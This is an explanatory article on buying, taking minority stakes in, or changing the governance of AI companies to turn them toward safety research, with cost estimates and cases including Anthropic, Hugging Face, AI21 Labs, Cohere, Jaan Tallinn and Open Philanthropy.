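# Buying or Investing in AI Companies to Turn Them Toward Safety Research

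## The proposal and how control of a company works

Some people who fear severe harm from advanced AI have proposed using money to change what AI companies work on. A safety-motivated buyer or investor, meaning a person or body that puts money into an AI company mainly to make its work safer, could buy the company outright, take a stake that gives it a say in the company's decisions, or change who governs the company. The aim is more safety research, which is work meant to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent severe harm. Capabilities research, by contrast, is meant to make AI systems more powerful, whatever the effect on safety.

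### The 2022 proposal

A short statement of the idea comes from a competition run in early 2022 by the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund offered $5,000 for any new project idea that it liked enough to add to its website, with a deadline of March 7 (Future Fund, 2022). At its launch, it had planned to distribute at least $100 million that year in grants and investments and thought it could spend up to $1 billion, so buying a start-up was at least conceivable.

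*Acquire and repurpose new AI startups for AI safety* proposes buying good start-ups and turning their missions toward safety, on the grounds that they already have the talented people, well-built infrastructure, established teams and managers that safety research is short of. The entry names as candidates Hugging Face, a model host (a company that stores, distributes or runs models made by others), and two developers of language models, AI21 Labs from Israel and Cohere from Canada. It argues that changing a company's mission should sometimes be feasible, because young companies have broad missions that are still in flux and because safer models can make better products. It adds that employees are easier to direct than academics, who like to follow their own ideas, and that some founders might rather sell to a non-profit than to a technology giant. If the plan worked, it could more than double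 the size of alignment research, the part of safety research concerned with a system's aims.

A buyer who turns a company toward safety may need a highly qualified replacement for its top management, and some employees may leave, especially if the new work calls for different skills or they dislike the new mission. The suggested remedy for both problems is to choose companies whose work is already close to safety. For example, a start-up that generates text would usually benefit from training its models with alignment techniques.

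With that remedy, the closer a company's work already is to the new mission, the fewer people will leave, but the less the purchase will change. If alignment techniques improve a text generator, an ordinary owner has a commercial reason to pay for them too. The entry also points out that large technology companies regularly buy small ones. This is good evidence that founders will sell, but weaker evidence that a new owner can change what the staff do, since large companies often buy a start-up for the work it is already doing.

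The Future Fund received close to 1,000 submissions, and the acquisition idea was not among the winners or honourable mentions. Two winning ideas concerned alignment research, but both proposed an organisation to supply it with data rather than the purchase of an existing AI company. The fund's team resigned in November 2022, as FTX collapsed, and expected many promised grants to go unpaid, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022).

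### Three routes

The 2022 entry proposes buying a company. The buyer acquires enough voting shares to choose the board, and usually all of them.

A minority stake is a shareholding too small to control the company by itself. Its holder relies on any rights that come with the investment, such as a board seat or conditions in the investment contract, and otherwise on persuasion.

A change of governance alters who picks the directors or what they must consider, and it does not require buying anything. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed its own governance after its third main round of fundraising. It amended its charter, a company's founding legal document, to create a special class of shares. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, only a trust can hold these shares, and the trust's arrangements are meant to keep its five trustees free of any financial interest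 in the company.

Buying a company takes a great deal of money and a willing seller. Buying a minority stake takes less money but leaves the decisions with other people. Changing a company's governance may cost little, but the people who hold power have to agree to give some of it up. These routes can also be combined. For example, a buyer who owned a whole company could rewrite its charter to make the new mission hard for a later owner to undo.

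### Who decides what in a company

Owning shares does not entitle anyone to tell an engineer what to work on. The details depend on where a company is incorporated, and many American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the board of directors in charge of managing a corporation, unless the charter or the law provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors. The board then appoints the chief executive, unless the bylaws set another procedure, and the chief executive and the managers below decide which teams exist, who works in them and how much computing power each team gets. Open Casebook, a legal teaching text, says that shareholders may like to think they run the business, but they do not. However, certain major transactions need their consent as well as the board's, as the State of Delaware explains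 in *The Delaware Way*.

Under the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote by default. In a company with 100 such shares and no special rules, the owner of 51 can dismiss the whole board without giving a reason and fill every seat, while the owner of 49 may be unable to fill any. Special rules can slow a majority owner down. Some companies, for example, divide their directors into three classes and elect one class each year. Shareholders in such a company can normally remove a director early only for cause, so a new majority owner might have to wait until the second annual meeting to fill most of the seats.

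Several terms recur in deals of this kind:

- Voting shares carry a vote on directors and other company matters. The Class A shares that Anthropic sold to the public in November 2026 have one vote each.
- Non-voting shares give a financial interest in the company but no vote, except where the law insists on one. Anthropic's Class N shares, which belong mainly to its strategic business partners, are an example.
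- A board seat gives its holder a vote in the board's decisions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, obtained one at OpenAI alongside a $30 million grant in 2017.
- A board observer attends meetings but cannot vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024.
- An acquihire is a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff, with or without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the chatbot start-up Inflection AI and paid to license its models, while Inflection itself stayed in business.

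An investor who wins a board seat chooses who fills it but cannot simply give that director orders, because directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole.

Shareholders' voting power can also differ from their financial stake. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a company issue classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers, and a charter can give one class the right to elect particular directors. Only that class can then remove them without cause. Anthropic does both, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. A single Class F share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The founders together own only about 10% of the company, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall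 Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The trust's Class T share elects a majority of the board.

Anyone who bought every Class A share under these terms would have 49.9% of the general vote but could not elect any director against the wishes of the founders and the trust. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and has to work through the directors it elects. A structure like this can protect a mission from owners who want only profit, but it equally prevents a safety-motivated buyer from taking control.

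Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, but those people cannot sue to enforce this duty. Only shareholders can, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Even then, a director who was informed and had no conflict of interest meets the duty as long as some person of sound judgment would have approved the decision. The law therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to force them to. They also have this freedom when selling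 the company. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) reports that a Delaware court held in July 2026 that it could not review such directors under the usual standard of getting the best price.

Legal rights are only part of an investor's power. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a research proposal from 2024, treats it as an open question whether investors could make a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the most capable level) build something its executives thought too dangerous. The answer probably varies with the company, the kind of decision and the time allowed. One reader replied that informal power deserved more study than formal power, citing the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft had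 no formal control over the company, but it could credibly threaten to hire away the staff. This suggests that a safety-motivated investor with few votes may still have a lot of influence, but also that a board may be unable to use its legal rights even when it has all of them.

### What redirection would mean

An observer can judge whether money has redirected a company partly by the share of its technical staff who work on safety and the shares of its computing power and publications devoted to safety research. Another test is whether someone responsible for safety can delay the release of a model.

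All of these measures can mislead. Managers can rename a team without changing its work. A company can raise safety's share of its published research by keeping its capabilities research secret, without doing any more safety work. Computing power is harder to misrepresent, because an hour a processor spends on safety can't be spent on anything else, but outsiders seldom see the figures. Alignment training that makes a chatbot more useful to customers could count as either safety or capabilities work, so a buyer who wanted to check on progress would have to settle what counts as safety before the deal.

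The percentage of staff who work on safety can also obscure changes in absolute numbers. Suppose a company has 200 technical staff, of whom 10 work on safety, and a new owner raises the safety share from 5% to 20%. If the company stays the same size, 30 people move from other work to safety. If the owner's money also lets it grow to 400 technical staff, 70 more people work on safety, but the staff doing other work grow from 190 to 320. The safety share is 20% in both cases, but only in the first does the company put less effort into other work.

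The power to delay a release ordinarily belongs to the chief executive, who answers to the board. A Delaware board can delegate most of its powers over management to a committee of one or more directors, so a safety committee could hold a veto over releases. A board that creates such a committee by resolution can normally abolish it the same way, but a veto written into the charter would be harder to remove. A public benefit corporation could record the other measures in its reports to shareholders. It must report on its progress at least every two years, against standards its board has chosen, and its charter can require it to publish the report or have a third party certify the work. The statute does not require the board to choose the share of computing power as one of its standards, but a safety-motivated owner could insist on it.

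### Moving a company or founding one

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up their own company, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* recounts, rather than trying to buy OpenAI. Founders of smaller ventures also set up new companies. One organisation supported by Catalyze Impact, which helps to start AI safety organisations, is building tools to automate safety research and chose to be a for-profit company so that it could grow quickly.

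Founders can write the charter before there are shareholders to object, and can hire people who already want to do safety research. But they have to build from scratch the teams and infrastructure that the 2022 entry proposed to buy. Redirecting an existing company to safety can also take people away from capabilities research, whereas a new company leaves the existing one in place and may compete with it. Founding is the natural comparison for any purchase because the same money could have paid for a new organisation.

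Supporters and critics of turning existing AI companies toward safety research disagree on four points. The first is whether skilled staff and computing power can be bought, since employees can resign and much of the hardware may be rented. The second is whether a new mission lasts once the company needs more money or changes hands. The third is whether the money speeds up AI development, which depends partly on replacement capital, the money other investors would have supplied if the safety-motivated investor had stayed out. The fourth is what the law allows a buyer, an investor or a board to do for safety when it costs the other shareholders money.

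## The case for buying a company and giving it a new mission

Funders usually pay for safety research through grants to academics and non-profit groups, or by hiring people one at a time. Buying a company costs far more up front. The argument for it is that the buyer gets several scarce resources at once and can direct them all toward a new goal.

### The premises

Buying a start-up that already trains models gives a funder a team that is used to working together. An experiment on a large language model needs researchers to design it, engineers to keep the training run going and managers to decide which experiment gets the processors first. A funder who hires these people separately has to wait for all of them to arrive and then learn to work together.

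AI21 Labs offers some support for this premise. In Globes' *AI21 Labs on track at last?* (November 2026), its chairman and co-founder, Yoav Shoham, says the infrastructure it built to develop language models now makes a different business possible. He was defending a costly decision, but the claim is plausible because the new business also trains models. However, a buyer also pays for many employees whom a research organisation would not need. Anyone who bought AI21 a few months before May 2026 would have paid for the 110 employees, out of 180, whom it laid off that month, including most of its marketing, sales, operations and product workers and several AI developers.

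Employees are also easier to direct than academics. A research grant usually pays for a project that the academic proposed, and a funder who wants something else may have to wait for the next round. An owner can have managers reassign a team within weeks. *Acquire and repurpose new AI startups for AI safety* adds that employees might find safety research more motivating than their company's existing mission. The premise that employees are easier to direct is most convincing for work that needs many people and brings little academic credit, such as building tests for models or repeating other people's experiments. It is less convincing for work that depends on new ideas, because assigning people a question doesn't ensure that they will have any. The premise also supports employing people over giving grants, but not buying a company over founding one, since a new non-profit laboratory would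 have employees too.

Young companies often change direction. AI21, for example, has changed its business focus four times since 2017, according to Globes. It began with Wordtune, an app that corrects and rewrites text. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and offered much the same service free, AI21 turned to language models for businesses. In March 2025 it launched Maestro, a system for managing models and the AI agents built on them. It now mainly trains existing models further for particular customers. A company that has changed this much in nine years could presumably take up safety research too. But each time, AI21 moved towards work it expected customers to pay for. A safety-motivated owner may ask for work that no customer wants, and would then have to replace the lost revenue.

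Some founders may prefer a buyer with a public purpose and might accept a lower price from one. This helps only as far as the founders control the sale, and outside investors usually own much of a start-up and want a return. Founders can also have a public purpose that differs from the buyer's. Hugging Face's founders, for example, cared about keeping AI models open to everyone, while a buyer worried about misuse might want to restrict some of them.

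The remaining premise is that a single trial would teach a lot. New AI start-ups keep appearing, so a method that worked once could work again. Suppose a trial has a probability *p* of success, and that success would lead to *n* purchases in all, including the trial itself. Each successful purchase is worth *v* more than the best other use of the money, and a failed trial loses *L*. The trial is then worth making if

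*p* × *n* × *v* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

If, to use invented figures, a first purchase had a one-in-five chance of success, each successful purchase gained $20 million and failure lost $50 million, success would have to lead to more than ten such purchases for the expected gain to exceed the expected loss. If failure lost $500 million, success would have to lead to more than a hundred. The value of information is therefore a good reason to try this with a small company but not with a large one.

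A single trial could also be hard to interpret. If half the staff left, the buyer might not know whether they disliked the new mission or the new managers, or had better offers. Ordinary takeovers already provide evidence about how many people stay after a sale, at no cost to philanthropists, but only a safety-motivated purchase could show whether commercial engineers do good safety research once an owner asks them to.

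### Hugging Face

Hugging Face was already expensive when the proposal appeared. In May 2022 it raised $100 million at a reported valuation of $2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Hugging Face raises $100M in funding at $2B valuation* (2022). A 2023 round valued it at $4.5 billion, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026). Each valuation is the price of a share in that round multiplied by the number of shares, so it is only a rough guide to what the owners would accept for the whole company.

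In 2025 Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from the chipmaker Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion. The founders refused because Nvidia would have become the largest minority shareholder and they wanted the platform to stay independent, according to a Financial Times report cited in Forlini's *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji* (2026). The chief executive, Clément Delangue, has not confirmed the offer, but refusing it would fit his stated views. He has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI (Lilly, *It's Official*, 2026). In July 2026 he was still arguing for competition over consolidation in *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

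About six weeks later, on September 3, Nvidia announced it had agreed to buy the whole company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Delangue came to him. Delangue told reporters that the company had turned down many earlier offers but had grown convinced Nvidia would be "the perfect home". He hoped Nvidia's support would help Hugging Face grow from 18 million users to 100 million.

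The earlier refusal is evidence for the 2022 argument's assumption that founders care who owns their company. But the sale shows that a founder worried about concentrated power may still choose one of the industry's most powerful companies as a buyer. Nvidia could offer infrastructure, engineers and worldwide reach as well as money, which few non-profit buyers could match.

Nvidia could also justify a price that made little sense given Hugging Face's own earnings. It agreed to pay about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of about $150 million. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision*, concludes that Nvidia was paying mainly for a strategic position. A portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) estimates that seven companies supply about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, and some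 of them are developing their own chips. Cheap, widely available models would give Nvidia more customers for its chips. An analyst also expects Nvidia to learn which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the technology press reports it.

A philanthropic buyer sells no chips and would gain none of these benefits, yet it would have had to outbid Nvidia, whose offer reflected them. Salesforce, a business software company that had already invested in Hugging Face, reportedly wanted to buy it too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).

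Nvidia will pay Hugging Face's shareholders about $11.9 billion in cash and put up to $1 billion of Nvidia shares into a retention package, meaning pay or shares that staff receive only if they stay after a deal. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026) gives this split in its summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. At its maximum, the package is nearly 8% of the total price, so Nvidia evidently did not assume that the staff would stay. The two companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, although the US Justice Department has asked how it would affect competition, as Asianet Newsable reports.

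Huang has promised that developers will remain free to choose their models, software frameworks, cloud providers and computing hardware, and that they will not need Nvidia's processors to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it. He has also promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting open models from every developer.

But he sets no period for these promises and names no outside body to check them. He does not say whether Nvidia's product teams may use the platform's data, or how the site will rank Nvidia's more than 500 models against those of its competitors. Eric Hartford, who created an open model called Dolphin, told Forlini that Hugging Face's Transformers software library acts as a gatekeeper for new models, and that Nvidia's ownership gives Hugging Face a reason to favour Nvidia. Nvidia could keep every promise and still make its own hardware the easiest to use. It does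 have a commercial reason to be fair, because developers who lost trust in the platform could move elsewhere.

The promises contain little about safety research. Huang lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia can help the platform improve, but he commits no staff or money to either. His promises protect the mission Hugging Face already had. They could even hinder an owner who wanted the platform to refuse dangerous models.

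### AI21 Labs

A large philanthropist could have afforded to buy AI21 in 2022. The company raised $64 million that July at a valuation of $664 million, according to AIwire's *NLP Specialist AI21 Labs Raises $64M* (2022). Buying it at that valuation would have taken about two-thirds of the $1 billion that the Future Fund thought it could spend that year. A 2023 funding round that included Nvidia and Google raised the valuation to $1.4 billion.

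In December 2025 the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy AI21 for $2–3 billion, or $10–15 million per employee. Calcalist described the possible deal as an acquihire and estimated AI21's revenue at only about $50 million. According to Verdict's account of the report, Nvidia mainly wanted the roughly 200 staff, many of whom have advanced degrees and experience in AI development.

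AI21 denied in January 2026 that it had discussed an acquisition with Nvidia. Globes pointed out that the denial did not rule out other arrangements, because large technology companies had begun to hire a start-up's staff and license its product instead of buying the company. Ori Goshen, then co-chief executive, had told staff in an email that AI21 was talking to several companies, including Nvidia. AI21 had also agreed on a $300 million investment round with Nvidia and Google that was never completed.

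Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, came closer to buying AI21. It signed a letter of intent, but the companies then dropped the plan, according to Globes' *מפטרת ומשנה מסלול*, a Hebrew-language analysis from May 2026. That month AI21 announced the 110 job cuts and stopped selling its language models, saying they did not bring in enough income on their own. Its investors still hoped to sell the company for several billion dollars, Globes reported. No one is known to have paid that much, so the $2–3 billion figure is best read as a reported offer rather than an established market value.

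### Cohere

Cohere had only about 60 employees when it raised $125 million in February 2022, as Hemmadi reported in *Toronto AI startup Cohere raises US$125M Series B led by Tiger Global* (2022). By 2026, investors in its latest round had valued it at $7 billion. In April 2026 it announced a plan to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German developer that had narrowed its work to specialised models for governments and regulated industries. The companies agreed terms in September.

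Cohere and Aleph Alpha value the combined company at about $20 billion, according to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI*. It will keep the Cohere name and have more than 1,000 staff, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The companies call the deal a merger, but a source told the Canadian news site BetaKit that Cohere, as the larger of the two, is in effect buying Aleph Alpha. The German retail conglomerate Schwarz Group has pledged €500 million to the combined company's next funding round (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of 2026 if regulators approved.

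A buyer would therefore find Cohere's mission much harder to change in 2026 than in 2022. The company now sells "sovereign AI", systems that let governments and businesses keep their data in their own country. The German and Canadian governments support the merger for this reason, and Schwarz Group wants to offer Cohere's products on its own cloud service. A new owner who turned the staff towards safety research would disappoint all of them. If young companies' missions are easy to change, as in the 2022 argument, they may stay that way for only a few years.

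### What each researcher would cost

A simple formula gives the price of each person whom a purchase moves to safety research:

cost per researcher = (*P* − *V*) ÷ (*N* × *s* × *m*)

Here *P* is the purchase price, including any retention package, and *V* is the value the buyer still holds afterwards, such as cash, contracts and shares it could sell. *N* is the number of staff, *s* is the fraction who stay, and *m* is the fraction of those remaining who move to safety research.

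Buying AI21 at the end of 2025, for example, would have brought in 200 staff for $2.5 billion, the middle of the reported price range. If 60% of them stayed and half of those moved to safety research (both shares are guesses), the buyer would get 200 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 60 researchers at about $42 million each. If the buyer still held $1 billion of value, the cost would fall to $25 million each. Calcalist's figure of $10–15 million per employee is lower because it counts all staff, and only 30% of them would end up in safety research under these assumptions.

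The result depends heavily on the guesses. The table keeps the price at $2.5 billion and the staff at 200.

| Share who stay | Share of those who move | Safety researchers | Cost each, no value left | Cost each, $1 billion left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 20 | $125 million | $75 million |
| 60% | 50% | 60 | $42 million | $25 million |
| 80% | 50% | 80 | $31 million | $19 million |
| 60% | 100% | 120 | $21 million | $12.5 million |
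| 90% | 80% | 144 | $17 million | $10 million |

The best results in the table are also the least likely. The people who move to safety research stop building and selling products, so *V* tends to fall as *m* rises. AI21 has revenue of about $50 million, so it would have to be worth 20 times revenue for the buyer to hold $1 billion. Another commercial owner might value it that highly while its whole staff worked on products, but probably not after most of them had stopped. For the combined Cohere, at $20 billion with 1,000 staff and the same 60% and 50%, the formula gives about $67 million per researcher if no value remains.

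Hiring directly looks much cheaper. If we also assume that a safety researcher costs $1 million a year in pay, computing power and overheads, 60 of them would cost $300 million over five years. The owner of AI21 would pay the same running costs on top of the purchase, bringing the total to $2.8 billion, or $1.8 billion if $1 billion of value remained. Even with a $20 million signing bonus for each of the 60 recruits, hiring directly would cost $1.5 billion over the five years.

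This comparison leaves out some advantages of buying. The acquired staff already know how to work together, while recruits might take a year or more to become a working team. Some of the acquired staff would also stop doing capabilities research. But these advantages would have to be worth $1.5–2.5 billion to close the gap with ordinary hiring. Part of that gap exists because a buyer pays shareholders for the company's commercial prospects, which a safety-motivated owner may then abandon.

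The prices are also large compared with philanthropic budgets. The Future Fund planned to spend at least $100 million across all its causes in 2022. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to give about $40 million for technical safety research over five months, which is close to $100 million a year. At that rate, buying AI21 would use 25 years of spending and buying Hugging Face about 129 years. Even at its much lower 2022 price, AI21 would use more than six years of spending.

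Unlike a grant, a purchase may return the buyer's money. The 2022 entry suggested that buying start-ups could even be profitable. For example, someone who had bought Hugging Face for $2 billion in 2022 and kept it on the same commercial course would have owned a company worth $12.93 billion in 2026. In the formula, *V* would exceed *P*, so the buyer would have made a net profit even after paying for any safety research done along the way.

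This is the best financial argument for buying early, but the owner could collect the gain only by selling shares, and selling the whole company would end the owner's control over its mission. The gain also depended on commercial growth, which a serious turn towards safety might have prevented. And a philanthropist choosing in 2022 would not have known which company would grow. AI21's valuation also rose at first, but its owners later failed to find a buyer.

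### Whether a struggling company is a bargain

AI21 might seem a better purchase in late 2026 than it was when Nvidia reportedly wanted to buy it. It has about 70 staff, mainly in research and product development, who no longer have to support a business selling models. Goshen told Globes that many of them stayed although they had other offers. They now further train existing models to suit a customer's needs, which is close to the way developers train models to behave as people intend. A buyer could reasonably expect more than half of such a team to move to safety research.

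A low price is a bargain only if the company has lost things that the buyer doesn't need. A research organisation would have little need for the sales staff and model customers that AI21 has lost. But the team could do less for safety research without Amnon Shashua, its best-known founder, who left in June 2026 after helping to start another AI company. AI21 also never raised the billions of dollars that its competitors spent on processors, so a buyer who wanted to study the most capable models would have to pay for computing power separately.

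The price may not fall far enough anyway. If 80% of the 70 staff stayed and 80% of those moved to safety research, the buyer would get about 45 researchers. At $5 million each, it could pay at most about $224 million, net of any value it kept. That is a third of AI21's July 2022 valuation and less than the roughly $336 million that investors have put into the company. Investors would have to accept a loss, and they have little reason to sell soon. In May 2026, AI21 still had plenty of cash from its 2023 funding round, and in October Huang praised its new business at an Nvidia conference in Berlin. A safety-motivated buyer would probably get a low price only if that business failed too, and by then more of the researchers might have left.

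The 2022 entry also suggested smaller and newer start-ups. If a company of 20 people cost $40 million (an invented price), and again 80% stayed and 80% of those moved to safety research, the buyer would get about 13 researchers for roughly $3 million each. A large funder could afford this as a trial. But a company that small has few managers and little infrastructure, so the buyer would lose some of what made a purchase attractive. Cohere, with 60 staff in early 2022, may have been closer to the right size. But it had just raised $125 million, so its founders and investors had little need to sell.

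## The case for taking a minority stake to gain a voice

A minority stake in an AI company costs far less than the whole company. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, paid about $60 million for shares in Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*. That is less than a tenth of AI21's valuation in July 2022. Tallinn still owned 1.15% of Anthropic in May 2026.

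A safety-motivated investor hopes that a minority stake will bring access to the people who run the company and some say in who sits on its board. Access and influence come most easily to early investors, because a young company has few shareholders and needs their money. If the company does well, the investor can also sell the shares and fund safety research elsewhere, even if the stake brought no influence.

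### Jaan Tallinn's investments

In 2008, Tallinn came across the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early voice on the dangers of AI, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*. Conversations with Yudkowsky convinced him that the danger was real. He then invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups, including several AI companies. He said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) that his aim was to "displace money that doesn't care".

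How much other investment Tallinn displaces depends on whether the funding round grows to include his money. If a company wants to raise $100 million and he invests $20 million of it, others can invest only $80 million, and the founders have fewer shareholders pressing them for quick profits. But if the company raises $120 million because of his offer, he has displaced nobody and has given it more to spend on AI development. Before investing in Anthropic, Tallinn asked Dario Amodei, its co-founder and chief executive, to seek offers from venture capital firms, Ámbito reports. He wanted to take another investor's place without adding to the total.

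Tallinn's fund missed the first main funding round of DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014, but joined the next two and ended up with only about 1%. He also sat on DeepMind's board, according to Semafor, so he had a voice that his shares alone would not have given him. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* quotes him telling an Estonian newspaper that he invests in AI companies simply to be present and talk to people.

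Tallinn had a larger role at Anthropic. He contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. In 2021 he led the company's first main funding round, the Series A, which raised $124 million. The lead investor in a round usually negotiates the price and terms that the others accept. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also took part. Reported valuations of the company in that round range from $461 million to $623 million.

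Tallinn wanted a director who would represent his worries about AI. Instead of taking a board seat himself, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run Yudkowsky's research institute and by then worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024.

An early investor's stake shrinks whenever the company issues new shares to others. If new investors get 10% of the enlarged company in each of five later rounds, someone who starts with 5% and buys no more ends up with 5% × 0.9⁵, or about 3%. Tallinn said that several rounds had considerably diluted his firm's holding in Anthropic (Äripäev, *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, 2025). His formal influence therefore declined as Anthropic became more important, although his shares became far more valuable.

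Tallinn had doubts from the start. He was glad to see a company focused on safety, but he called its creation "proliferation" because another competitor might speed up AI development. In April 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, and neither Anthropic nor the other AI laboratories he had funded had signed it. He complained that people at these companies were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's co-founders, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions.

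The letter was a hard test of an investor's influence, since it asked companies to stop their main work for six months. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading developers and said it had held back Claude to address safety concerns. But this is weak evidence that his money changed anything. Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI partly because they thought it gave safety too little attention, so they would probably have been cautious without him. Tallinn himself concluded that governments should limit the computing power companies use to train new models.

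### Investing and giving away the proceeds

By 2025 Tallinn was defending his investments mainly on other grounds. He described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so refusing to invest would not stop them. He can also give more when he is richer, and his donations are most needed if AI progresses quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to rise most.

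This last point makes the shares a kind of insurance. Let *W* be the money a donor has available and *v* the good that each dollar does. The expected good is then

E[*W* × *v*] = E[*W*] × E[*v*] + Cov(*W*, *v*)

The covariance, Cov(*W*, *v*), is positive if the donor tends to have more money when each dollar does more good. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar spent on safety does two units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. The table uses invented figures to compare AI shares with an ordinary fund of the same expected value.

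| Investment | Money available if progress is fast | Money available if progress is slow | Expected good (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fund | $160 million | $160 million | 240 |
| AI shares, all sold in time | $300 million | $20 million | 310 |
| AI shares, one-third sold in time if progress is fast | $100 million | $20 million | 110 |

The last row shows the policy's main weakness, which is that shares in a private company are hard to sell. Tallinn has acknowledged that his policy doesn't work well if powerful AI arrives very soon. In this example, the donor would have to sell about 77% of the AI shares in time to do as much good as with the ordinary fund. The calculation assumes that buying the shares does not make AI more dangerous.

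Tallinn's published list of donations shows about $170 million for AI safety, ERR reports. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, his stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had paid. A tenth of that would fund more than 15 years of technical safety research at Open Philanthropy's early-2025 rate of spending. But Anthropic has barred some holders of more than 0.5% from selling for up to a year, according to Ámbito, and the shares fell below $83 within a week of the offering. Tallinn has not announced what he will do with the money.

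Many of Anthropic's staff face a similar delay and cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

The profits were also partly luck. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites a CNBC report that Tallinn did not expect Anthropic to make money when he invested. He may have been right to invest for influence and later to value the returns, but because the returns surprised even him, they are a poor guide to what the next such stake would earn.

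Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. A shareholder who might gain billions has an obvious reason to think well of the company, so critics may find their judgment hard to trust. Tallinn said that the risk of seeming to approve had made him hesitate too, and that he discussed it with Yudkowsky at the time. He also accepted that his reasoning looks weaker as a policy for every investor who shares his fears than as one person's choice. Even so, a world in which he had declined did not seem obviously better to him.

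### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy gained a voice at OpenAI without buying any shares. In March 2017, when OpenAI was still only a non-profit, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years. In return, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee the organisation's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money.

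OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the broader arrangement. It wanted to work closely with an organisation that did leading research, employed top researchers and was trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Such an organisation could give safety researchers a good place to work, make their field more respectable and help shape policy if transformative AI seemed close.

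Open Philanthropy thought the grant had a relatively small chance of a very large effect. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, the study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. The two organisations had earlier disagreed about whether distributing AI widely would make it safer, and Open Philanthropy hoped their different views would lead to useful discussions.

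Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniela later co-founded Anthropic with her brother.

These ties probably made it easier for Karnofsky to learn what was happening at OpenAI. They also made it harder for him to judge the organisation independently, which is part of a director's job. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates, and at least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI.

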